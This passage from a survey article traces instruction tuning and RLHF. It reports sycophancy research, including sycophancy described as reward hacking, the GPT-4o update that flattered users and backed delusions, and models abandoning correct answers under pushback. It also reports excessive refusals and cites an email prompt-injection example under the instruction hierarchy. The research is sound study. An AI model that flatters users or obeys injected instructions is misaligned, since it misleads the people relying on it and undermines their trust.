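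The remedy caused almost no loss of capability. Scores on two sets of difficult questions changed by −1.6% to +0.6%, no more than when the researchers continued the original instruction tuning instead.

Data meant to make models more useful seems to have caused sycophancy, and data from similar sources reduced it. The FLAN team had also used several of the 17 datasets, including the film reviews in SST-2. The reason for looking for the problem came from alignment research. Wei and colleagues describe sycophancy as a basic form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits its raters' preferences, and they worried about models that may one day solve problems humans can't.

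### Sycophancy at each stage of training

Later studies of other models partly support the finding. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured three models whose developers had published versions from each stage of training. On questions from the same three opinion tests, the models sided with the user this often (50% would be neutral):

| Model | Base (%) | After SFT (%) | After preference training (%) | Final (%) |
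|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

Researchers have often blamed sycophancy on RLHF and other preference training methods. In these models, most of it was already there by the end of SFT, but SFT wasn't always the stage that added it. Most of SmolLM3's increase came from extra training between pretraining and SFT, and OLMo 3's largest increase came from the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

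Human preferences could still be partly responsible for the increase in sycophancy. Much of the SFT data came from other companies' models, which had been through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that researchers have been using "sycophancy" for two different behaviours. One is deferring to a claim in the prompt, as Flan-PaLM did with the professor, and the other is giving up an answer after the user objects to it.

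For claims in the prompt, they measured how far the model's own answer $\hat{a}$ was ahead of the user's suggestion $x$ before the user suggested anything:

$$\text{gap}_0 = \log p_0(\hat{a}) - \log p_0(x)$$

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead, and the model can switch to the user's answer only if the push is at least as large as the lead. In an invented example, a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the user's wrong answer 0.25, while a tuned model gives them 0.8 and 0.1. The leads, as natural logs of the probability ratios, are 0.69 and 2.08. A push of 1 makes the base model switch but not the tuned one, although the suggestion influenced both equally. Someone who only counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that tuning had made the model less open to influence.

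Measured this way, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to a stranger who was usually wrong. Later training roughly preserved this ranking of sources and, in some models, made the differences much larger. This fits the PaLM results, where larger base models were more sycophantic and instruction tuning increased sycophancy further.

By contrast, base models mostly kept their answers when told "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every fine-tuned model gave up correct answers more often than its base model did at the same level of certainty. Tülu 3 backed down most often right after SFT and somewhat less often after preference training. This is good evidence that instruction tuning can teach a model to back down.

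However, Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with another test of pushback. Their three base models abandoned 59% to 78% of their correct answers to maths and medical questions, and all did so less often after SFT. Yang and colleagues had the models write free answers and then challenged them with increasingly strong rebuttals, the last of which cited sources, whereas Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection. Base models aren't built to hold a conversation, so their scores probably depend a lot on how the test is designed. The comparison on the opinion tests is more reliable because it needs only one reply.

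### User approval and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to give it a more intuitive personality. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea they gave it. According to VentureBeat (2025), some reported that it supported delusions and destructive plans.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. User feedback of this kind can favour agreeable answers. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

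Changing the weight given to user ratings can reverse which answer wins. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan, and the main signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If user ratings count for 20%, the frank answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If they count for half, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, even if nobody decided that flattery was good.

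OpenAI's checks before the launch also missed the problem. Its automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, yet none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

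The omission is striking because OpenAI had already written that it didn't want this behaviour. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its document on how models should behave, has a section against sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

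OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. But users' approval had helped cause the problem and get the update through testing. Users complained because the flattery was so blatant, and a milder version might have kept its good ratings and remained in use.

Later evidence suggests this danger is real. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes experiments with 2,405 people, published in *Science* in March 2026 by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI about a personal conflict, people were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that AI more and were more eager to use it again. A developer who chose an assistant based on these users' preferences would have chosen the sycophantic one, even though it gave them worse advice.

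### Sycophancy in 2026

The same *Science* study compared how 11 models and people answered requests for advice. People approved of what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In about 2,000 cases where most users of a Reddit forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

Developers have reported less sycophancy since GPT-4o. Wizwand's benchmark page *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for its successor, gpt-5-main, where lower is better. Anthropic found sycophancy "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

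*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a November 2026 Russian press report by Губайловский, describes a Stanford study that repeated published tests of 50 quirks and weaknesses on 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the problems had practically disappeared, after about 16 months on average. Three had become worse, including sycophancy.

The opposite of sycophancy can also be a fault. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, give the example of a user who believes the earth is flat and whose friends have just humiliated them for it. A model shouldn't agree in order to comfort them, but it also shouldn't lecture them on physics and ignore the humiliation. *FIGS* tested eight widely used models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing. The models tended either to give in or, when told to put accuracy first, to become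 cold and dismissive. The test doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because it favoured scenarios that another model had already failed.

Pulipaka and colleagues also conclude that nobody has yet established a reliable way to fix sycophancy during training. Even carefully filtered data can produce it, in both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The Flan-PaLM remedy worked on short questions with fixed answer choices, where a program could generate the right response. When a user asks about a quarrel with a friend, somebody has to judge which answer would be honest and kind, and the user's own rating is a poor guide to that.

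## What present-day assistants are trained on

Some of the data behind FLAN and T0 is still in use. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes the data it trains its assistants on. Two of them, Tülu 3 (2024) and OLMo 3 Instruct (2025), were each trained on about 90,000 examples from a collection that Google built largely out of FLAN, T0's prompts and Super-NaturalInstructions. These made up 9.6% of the supervised examples for Tülu 3 and 4.2% for OLMo 3 Instruct. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training data for their leading assistants, so outsiders can't show whether those assistants were trained on data from FLAN or T0.

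### The Flan Collection

In 2022, Google researchers merged the main public instruction datasets to train Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM, the model whose answers agreed with the mathematics professor's false sums. *The Flan Collection* (Longpre, Hou and colleagues, 2023) released the merged data and tested which parts mattered. The data contain 1,836 tasks and about 15 million examples. They combine three older collections with dialogues, programming tasks and chain-of-thought examples, in which the reasoning comes before the answer.

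Most earlier projects had trained models either on bare instructions or on prompts with worked examples. Ouyang and colleagues had mixed the two for InstructGPT but hadn't tested the effect of mixing them. When Longpre and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter T5, adding a small share of either kind of prompt improved results on the other, although they had expected a trade-off, especially in small models. When they left worked-example prompts out of training, the model's score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, fell from 52.4 to 38.7 when the test included worked examples, and from 50.3 to 47.3 when it didn't. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks tested without worked examples, however, the model did slightly better when its training had left them out (27.6 against 26.2).

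Reversed tasks, which both FLAN and T0 had used, mattered more than they had seemed to in 2021. Without them, the zero-shot MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7. The older data was also still useful. When the researchers left out one source at a time from an equally weighted mixture, removing T0's data lowered the MMLU score by 2.6 points and removing FLAN's lowered it by 1.6, while removing any other source lowered it by at most 0.5.

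Longpre and colleagues left out human feedback, partly because so little of it was public, but they still described instruction tuning as part of a line of work meant to "align" models with human preferences. The FLAN team hadn't presented it that way in 2021. Measuring the alignment field's output by counting papers that use the word will therefore include work that didn't begin as alignment research.

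### Twelve open datasets compared

By 2023, developers of open models could fine-tune them on academic datasets, examples written by volunteers, or the output of OpenAI's models. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA models separately on 12 such datasets, all in the same chat format. They tested the models on knowledge, reasoning, programming, languages other than English, open-ended requests and safety.

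The table gives some of their results for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. For open-ended requests, GPT-4 judged whether a response was better than text-davinci-003's. ToxiGen measures how often a model produces hateful text about groups of people when prompted to, so lower is better. The TruthfulQA score here counts only answers that are both true and informative.

| Training data | Exam questions (MMLU, %) | Open-ended requests (% preferred) | Toxic responses (ToxiGen, %) | TruthfulQA (%) |
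|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.3 | not tested | 82.6 | 23.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.2 | 77.3 | 26.2 |
| Flan Collection | 50.6 | 3.2 | 61.4 | 33.4 |
| Chain-of-thought examples | 44.2 | 6.0 | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| Dolly (written by people) | 45.6 | 13.7 | 78.9 | 32.9 |
| Open Assistant (written by people) | 43.3 | 58.1 | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| Self-Instruct (GPT-3) | 30.4 | 5.0 | 89.3 | 22.4 |
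| Unnatural Instructions (text-davinci-002) | 46.4 | 8.4 | 55.7 | 31.7 |
| Alpaca (text-davinci-003) | 45.0 | 21.9 | 58.1 | 39.8 |
| Code-Alpaca (text-davinci-003) | 42.5 | 15.8 | 92.0 | 26.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca (text-davinci-003 and GPT-4) | 46.9 | 63.1 | 1.2 | 56.7 |
| Baize (ChatGPT) | 43.7 | 21.9 | 41.2 | 43.9 |
| ShareGPT (users' shared chats) | 49.3 | 70.5 | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Tülu (seven datasets combined) | 49.3 | 56.5 | 0.1 | 41.6 |

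No single dataset was best at everything. The Flan Collection produced the highest score on exam questions and the lowest on open-ended requests. It also cut the programming score from 28.6 to 16.8. Chain-of-thought examples raised the score on school maths from 14.5 to 40.0, the largest gain from any single dataset. Wang and colleagues got the best average score by combining seven datasets, including the Flan Collection, and named the resulting models Tülu.

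The open-ended scores probably exaggerate the Flan Collection's weakness. Its responses averaged 31 tokens, compared with 358 for ShareGPT, and GPT-4's preferences had a 0.96 correlation with the number of different tokens in a response. But people had clearly preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 trained on FLAN, so GPT-4's bias toward long answers probably doesn't fully explain the low scores.

The least toxic models were mostly trained on the output of GPT-4 or on users' shared chats. Training on Self-Instruct, which was generated by a GPT-3 with no safety training, made LLaMA slightly more toxic. Some of the imitating models were even less toxic than ChatGPT, which gave toxic responses 27.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusals and declined anything moderately toxic.

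Open Assistant shows that volunteers could supply similar behaviour, but adding other data easily weakened it. Toxic responses rose from 5.2% with Open Assistant alone to 76.9% when the researchers combined it with the Flan Collection, Dolly and the chain-of-thought examples, in a mixture that was about 14% Open Assistant. The figures also vary a lot with model size. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on Open Assistant alone gave toxic responses 39.2% of the time.

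### Two published recipes

Ai2 kept the Tülu name for later recipes. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, whose pretraining data is not public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documented the pretraining as well. Ai2 announced another fully open model, Olmo Hybrid, in March 2026, but presented it mainly as a change of network architecture.

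Both recipes have the same three stages after the base model:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example responses.
2. Preference tuning on pairs of better and worse responses.
3. Reinforcement learning, mostly on tasks whose answers a program can check.

The versions of OLMo 3 include Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct, which answers directly. The developers trained Instruct starting from Think's supervised model. In a test on an intermediate version, this raised the average score by 3.3 points.

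The supervised examples for Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 Instruct divide up as follows:

| Kind of example | Tülu 3 (% of 939,344) | OLMo 3 Instruct (% of 2,152,112) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.6 | 12.5 |
| Programming | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| General conversation | 12.4 | 14.4 |
| Safety and declining requests | 11.8 | 5.1 |
| Many languages (Aya) | 10.6 | 4.6 |
| Flan Collection | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| Precise instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs | 3.2 | 6.4 |
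| Science and tables | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Logic puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 0 | 21.9 |
| Using tools, such as web search | 0 | 10.6 |

The Flan Collection's share fell by more than half between Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 Instruct because the rest of the dataset grew. Tülu 3 has 89,982 examples from the collection and OLMo 3 Instruct has 89,981. The collection's influence on Tülu 3's training was probably smaller than its 9.6% share of the examples, because its responses are short and Lambert and colleagues gave every token equal weight.

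The Flan Collection also appears earlier in OLMo 3's training. After ordinary pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained the base model on 100 billion tokens of selected text, a stage they call midtraining, and 5 billion of these came from the Flan Collection. That is about 20 times as many tokens as Google used to fine-tune the original FLAN. Think's supervised data contains no Flan examples, but Think starts from this base model, so it has still been trained on them. In an experiment with an earlier midtraining mixture, including instructions and written-out reasoning raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7.

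Many old datasets are now standard tests, so a model trained on them may be tested on questions from its training data. The FLAN team had less reason to worry about this. Ettinger and colleagues removed more than 60,000 examples of DROP, a reading and arithmetic test, from sources such as the Flan Collection. When they trained without the overlapping material, scores dropped on some tests but not others.

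Tülu 3's safety examples come from three datasets. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix contributed 50,000 examples each and include direct requests for harmful help, attempts to trick the model and harmless requests. CoCoNot contributed 10,983 and also covers requests that a model should decline for other reasons, such as being incomplete or asking for something the model can't do. It pairs such requests with similar ones that the model should answer, and Lambert and colleagues found that this helped to prevent excessive refusals.

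Tülu 3's datasets build on earlier work by members of the same team, but OpenAI's models wrote some of the prompts, and GPT-4o wrote new responses to replace those from weaker models. OpenAI had already given GPT-4o safety training, so Tülu 3 inherits some of its caution from data that nobody outside OpenAI has seen. Much of the general conversation data consists of real users' chats with GPT-4, so it also carries the effects of OpenAI's private training data. For OLMo 3 Instruct, the team replaced responses from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1.

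### What each kind of data adds

Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model several times, leaving out one kind of supervised data each time. The data included WildChat, a collection of users' chats, and persona data, which consists of exercises that GPT-4o wrote after being told to imagine a particular person, such as a machine learning researcher.

| Data left out | Safety | School maths | Precise instructions | Open-ended requests | Average of all tests |
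|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 60.1 |
| Safety | 74.7 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 58.0 |
| WildChat | 95.2 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 58.9 |
| Persona | 93.9 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 58.6 |
| Mathematics | 93.5 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 58.2 |

Each kind of data mostly affected the skill it targeted. Removing the safety data lowered the safety score by 18.4 points and changed little else, much as Bianchi and colleagues had found with LLaMA. The model still scored 74.7 on safety, which could reflect the base model's existing behaviour or refusals in the training responses that OpenAI's models wrote. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

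Every Tülu 3 run included the Flan Collection, so the runs don't show its effect. The OLMo 3 team came closer to measuring this with OLMo 2, starting from 100,000 mixed examples and adding one kind of data at a time. Adding the Flan Collection raised the average score from 29.0 to 30.3, with the largest gains on difficult reasoning tasks (29.5 to 35.0) and school maths (30.1 to 34.7). The score on open-ended requests stayed at 5.8, while adding WildChat instead raised it to 19.2. The starting mixture came from an OLMo 2 dataset that may already have included some Flan examples, in which case the test understates their value.

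In the same experiment, adding safety data lowered the programming score from 23.2 to 14.0, and adding examples of precise instructions lowered it almost as much, to 14.6. Both drops could have occurred because the added data diluted a small mixture, so the drop from safety data does not necessarily contradict the Tülu 3 result.

### Preference tuning and checkable answers

Tülu 3's second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons as RLHF does but needs no separate reward model. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The version that Lambert and colleagues chose maximizes

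$$\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the supervised model it started from, $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens, and $\beta$ is 5. As in InstructGPT's reward model, $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Here, a response's score is how much likelier it has become per token since training began.

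Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response has risen by 10, and that of a 50-token rejected response has fallen by 10. The scores are 5 × 10/100 = 0.5 and 5 × (−10)/50 = −1. The difference of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.82 for the right choice, up from 0.5 at the start. Dividing by length helps stop the model from learning that longer responses are better.

For each prompt, four models wrote responses, and GPT-4o, rather than a person, rated them from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, following instructions, honesty and truthfulness. The highest-rated response became the chosen one. In a separate test, RLHF with a reward model did about as well as DPO on average, but it took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took four hours on one.

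The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, replaces the reward model with a program. A response scores 10 if its answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, minus a penalty if the model being trained moves too far from the starting model. The roughly 30,000 prompts are maths problems and instructions a program can check, such as to write a required number of words.

The 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows after each stage:

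| Test | Supervised | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

The two later stages made the model more useful and less safe. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score fell too, from 94.4 to 88.3. This is probably partly because GPT-4o's ratings covered helpfulness and honesty but not harmlessness, so a full answer to a dangerous request could be rated above a refusal, though Lambert and colleagues didn't test this. The same stages raised the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Think's score from 65.8 to 70.7, so the decline isn't inevitable, but that score was still well below the Instruct version's 87.6.

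Ettinger and colleagues used preference tuning to improve the reasoning of OLMo 3 Think, whereas earlier work, they note, used it mainly to fit models to human preferences and values. They took each chosen response from Qwen3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and each rejected one from a version with about a fiftieth of the parameters. Training Think to imitate the larger model's responses made it worse, but training it on the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses made it better. A method that grew out of RLHF had become a way to improve maths and programming, so alignment and capability research have influenced each other.

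Other open developers combine these methods differently. Laubrock lists the stages of Apertus 1.5, another model with public training data, as supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. One experimental version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, but midtraining had already included a lot of instruction data.

### Written rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

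The leading companies say more about how they want their models to behave than about the data they train them on. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. The document ranks instructions in a chain of command, with OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Web pages and other material the model reads while working have no authority of their own.

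FLAN and T0 did not need to rank instructions by source, because their prompts came from a single source and the right response was always to do the task. But an assistant that reads someone's email may find a message that says to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and it should treat this as part of the text, not as an order. OpenAI researchers described a way to train this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024). Using generated examples, they trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction when it was compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and to respond as if it had never seen the instruction when it conflicted with them. This made GPT-3.5 more resistant to attacks, including some kinds that were not in its training.

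OpenAI has also trained models to reason about its written rules before answering. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues explained the procedure:

1. Give a reasoning model a request together with the relevant safety policy, and have it work out a response that follows the policy.
2. Have a second model, which can also see the policy, score the results, and keep the good ones.
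3. Remove the policy from the prompts and fine-tune a model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the second model's scores as rewards.

People write the policies but none of the example responses. The third step resembles what Askell and colleagues did in 2021, when they trained a model to behave as if their 14 conversations were still in its prompt.

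Anthropic has used written principles since 2022, when its researchers had a model criticise and revise its own responses according to a short list they called a constitution. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution for Claude. It tells Claude to trust Anthropic most, then generally the businesses that build on the model, then users. Anthropic says Claude uses the document to produce training conversations and rank possible responses.

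Every stage here is still a form of supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The main difference from FLAN is that Wei and colleagues took the right answers from the labels in existing datasets, while OpenAI and Anthropic write down a standard and have models produce examples and judge them against it. This lets them include requests that no labelled dataset covers, such as those the model should refuse.

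### Where the evidence of descent stops

Neither company's documents list the datasets used in its supervised training or their proportions. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues checked the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, and found that none had publicly available post-training data. Leading assistants may or may not have been trained on data from the Flan Collection.

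Researchers have tried to recover such data from the models themselves. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes giving OLMo 2 only the markers that open a user's turn, letting it generate text, and comparing the result with its 939,000 supervised examples, which is possible because Ai2 published them. Someone could also look for Flan examples in a closed model's output, but finding them would prove little about fine-tuning, since the Flan data is public and could have been in the pretraining data.

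The strongest evidence of inheritance is a shared dataset. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 were both trained on FLAN data, and so was Moxin, a 7-billion-parameter model from another team. *7B Fully Open Source Moxin-LLM/VLM* (2024) reports fine-tuning on the whole Tülu 3 mixture, which includes FLAN's tasks, so Moxin's developers didn't need to choose FLAN separately.

One project can adopt another's methods without using its data. Lambert and colleagues describe Tülu 3's training stages as a development of the recipe that InstructGPT pioneered, although their examples and their source of preferences are different. That recipe traces back to OpenAI's alignment team, while the Flan examples in Tülu 3's training data trace back to academic NLP. The developers' records are detailed enough to distinguish the two origins.

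Similar methods can also have separate origins. OpenAI's first instruct model predates Natural Instructions, FLAN and T0, although the company could have added their data or borrowed their techniques later. Even a list of OpenAI's training tasks might not show whether it did, because FLAN and T0 converted many of the same public datasets, and a third team could have converted them independently.

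## Whether these methods would have come without safety researchers

Safety researchers at OpenAI developed RLHF for language models, while instruction tuning came mostly from NLP researchers. If the safety researchers had worked on something else, instruction tuning would probably have arrived at most a few months later, because several groups developed it within a year. The effect on RLHF is harder to judge, and two people in AI safety argued about it at length in the comments on Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post defending work that some of his colleagues thought had done more harm than good.

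### Who got there first

Christiano first wrote about the idea behind RLHF in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but his manager Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, persuaded him to use real people's judgements. That project went surprisingly well. A first attempt with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, another OpenAI researcher, then built a larger team, which finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

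Neither of them saw RLHF as the final goal. Christiano wanted to work on cases where people can't easily judge what an AI has done, and the methods he had in mind all involved learning from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on them was impractical.

| Date | Work | Developer | Use of human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
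| 2017 | Reinforcement learning from human comparisons | Christiano and others | Yes |
| 2019 | RLHF on language models | Irving's team at OpenAI | Yes |
| January 2021 | First instruct models on the API | OpenAI | No |
| April 2021 | Natural Instructions | Mostly universities and the Allen Institute | No |
| September 2021 | FLAN | Google | No |
| October 2021 | T0 | BigScience | No |
| January 2022 | LaMDA | Google | Ratings, but no reinforcement learning |
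| March 2022 | InstructGPT | OpenAI's alignment team | Yes |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI | Yes |

When several groups independently develop the same idea, the first to publish brings it forward only by the time until the second would have published. By this measure, OpenAI's early instruct models brought instruction tuning forward by three months, the gap before Natural Instructions, or by eight months, the gap before FLAN, if only large models count. FLAN and T0 would presumably have appeared even without any safety researchers, since neither team was working on safety.

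The argument fails if the later groups were copying the earlier ones. FLAN and T0 came out a month apart, too close together for one to have prompted the other. A shared cause is more likely. GPT-3 had shown in 2020 that a large model could do many tasks from a prompt, though unreliably, and anyone could turn public NLP datasets into instructions. The other groups might have taken a hint from OpenAI's January 2021 model, but Natural Instructions clearly grew out of the Allen Institute's own work on question answering.

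Simultaneous discovery is weaker evidence that others would have collected the data that made InstructGPT better than the versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on the FLAN and T0 datasets. That advantage came partly from realistic requests, which OpenAI had because it had customers. An academic group could have paid people to write such requests, and Open Assistant's volunteers later wrote some for free, but nobody published a comparable dataset in 2021.

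No similar cluster of independent groups formed around RLHF. Anthropic used it in 2022, but many of its researchers had come from OpenAI. Irving had moved to DeepMind, so adoption there wouldn't have been independent either. Lambert's history in the RLHF Book dates RLHF on language models to 2019–2022 and starts a separate "ChatGPT Era" in 2023.

By early 2022 Google had LaMDA, plenty of money and thousands of human ratings, but it used the ratings only for filtering and supervised training. Either RLHF was not obvious to capable engineers with a commercial reason to want it, or those simpler uses looked good enough. Either explanation implies that, without OpenAI's safety researchers, RLHF would have been delayed longer than instruction tuning.

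### Christiano and Habryka on ChatGPT

Christiano's critics thought that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He replied that RLHF was not yet very important to companies' income, because supervised training on good responses worked nearly as well and developers could fix many obvious problems with cruder tricks. He expected RLHF to matter more over time, but thought that the more it mattered, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. He also expected any delay to be partly undone, because people would underestimate the models for longer and then invest faster once they realised their mistake.

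Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's success. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, which he guessed was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited RLHF with most of it. He didn't think others would have done the same work. No other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system in the year and a half since GPT-3, he argued, apart from Anthropic with its former OpenAI staff. (The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was in fact nearly two and a half years, which helps his case.)

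Christiano answered that the base model had also improved a lot between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on which OpenAI built ChatGPT. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because of how OpenAI had trained and released it. It was an easy-to-try conversational assistant for ordinary users, most of whom hadn't realised how good language models had become. He thought the effect would have been "very similar" with supervised training on good dialogues.

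Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about who else would have done it. Christiano pointed to John Schulman, whose team he thought had built ChatGPT. Dwarkesh Patel's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* also credits Schulman with leading its creation. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3, so Christiano expected him to try RLHF or something equally good. Habryka found the example unimpressive because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

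Schulman is a poor test case for either of them, because a person with both motives doesn't show what people with only one would have done. Habryka asked for an example of an RLHF team at another organisation with no ties to Christiano. That would have been much better evidence, but Christiano didn't name one.

### From $10 billion to weeks

At first, Christiano called the $10 billion figure totally unreasonable. Many other things had also affected investment, including GPT-3, Google's decisions and the existence of OpenAI itself. If each got credit on this scale, he said, the effects would add up to far more than the variation there was to explain.

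Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft, and that it could easily vary by about 50% from year to year. He attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to which products succeeded. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8–20% of that amount, which seemed modest for the most successful AI product so far.

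Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower category of investment. With Habryka's definition, he was happy to agree that ChatGPT might have raised the total by 2–5%. He also corrected his own objection in Habryka's favour. When independent causes combine, their variances add up, not their effects. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, there is room for 100 independent causes that each move it by $10 billion:

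$$100 \times (\$10\text{ billion})^2 = (\$100\text{ billion})^2$$

The sizes of the effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times the standard deviation, but the effects mostly cancel because some raise investment and others lower it. A long list of $10 billion causes is therefore quite possible.

The remaining disagreement was about time. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards advanced AI than most AI investment does, making each dollar perhaps three to five times as important. Christiano had estimated the effect of a 2–5% rise in total investment at one or two weeks, which this multiplier alone would increase to 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka also saw some chance that a race between Microsoft and Google would matter much more,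 partly by making regulation harder.

These estimates are for ChatGPT, not for RLHF. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so its share would be at least four to eight weeks. Christiano would assign it much less. In a footnote to the post, he guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two men were closer on the size of ChatGPT's effect than on RLHF's part in it. None of these numbers comes from a checkable model or dataset.

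### The text-davinci models

The best available comparison seemed to be between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which shared a GPT-3.5 base. OpenAI trained the first with supervised learning and the second with PPO. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the second was only modestly better.

Users' impressions in the discussion were mixed. One person who had used the API most days for about a year noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less clear one after that. Another ran small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found its conversation unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was plainly better on the day it came out. The big improvement the first person noticed reflects both a better base model and fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning could do by itself.

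Even a perfect comparison of the two models would mostly have tested whether a reward model and PPO improve on imitating the best-rated answers, which is a narrower question than the one in dispute. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on outputs that people had rated, so it too learned from human preferences. Some participants counted this as a kind of reinforcement learning, while others found that usage confusing. If the reward model and PPO add little, safety researchers could still deserve credit for collecting the ratings.

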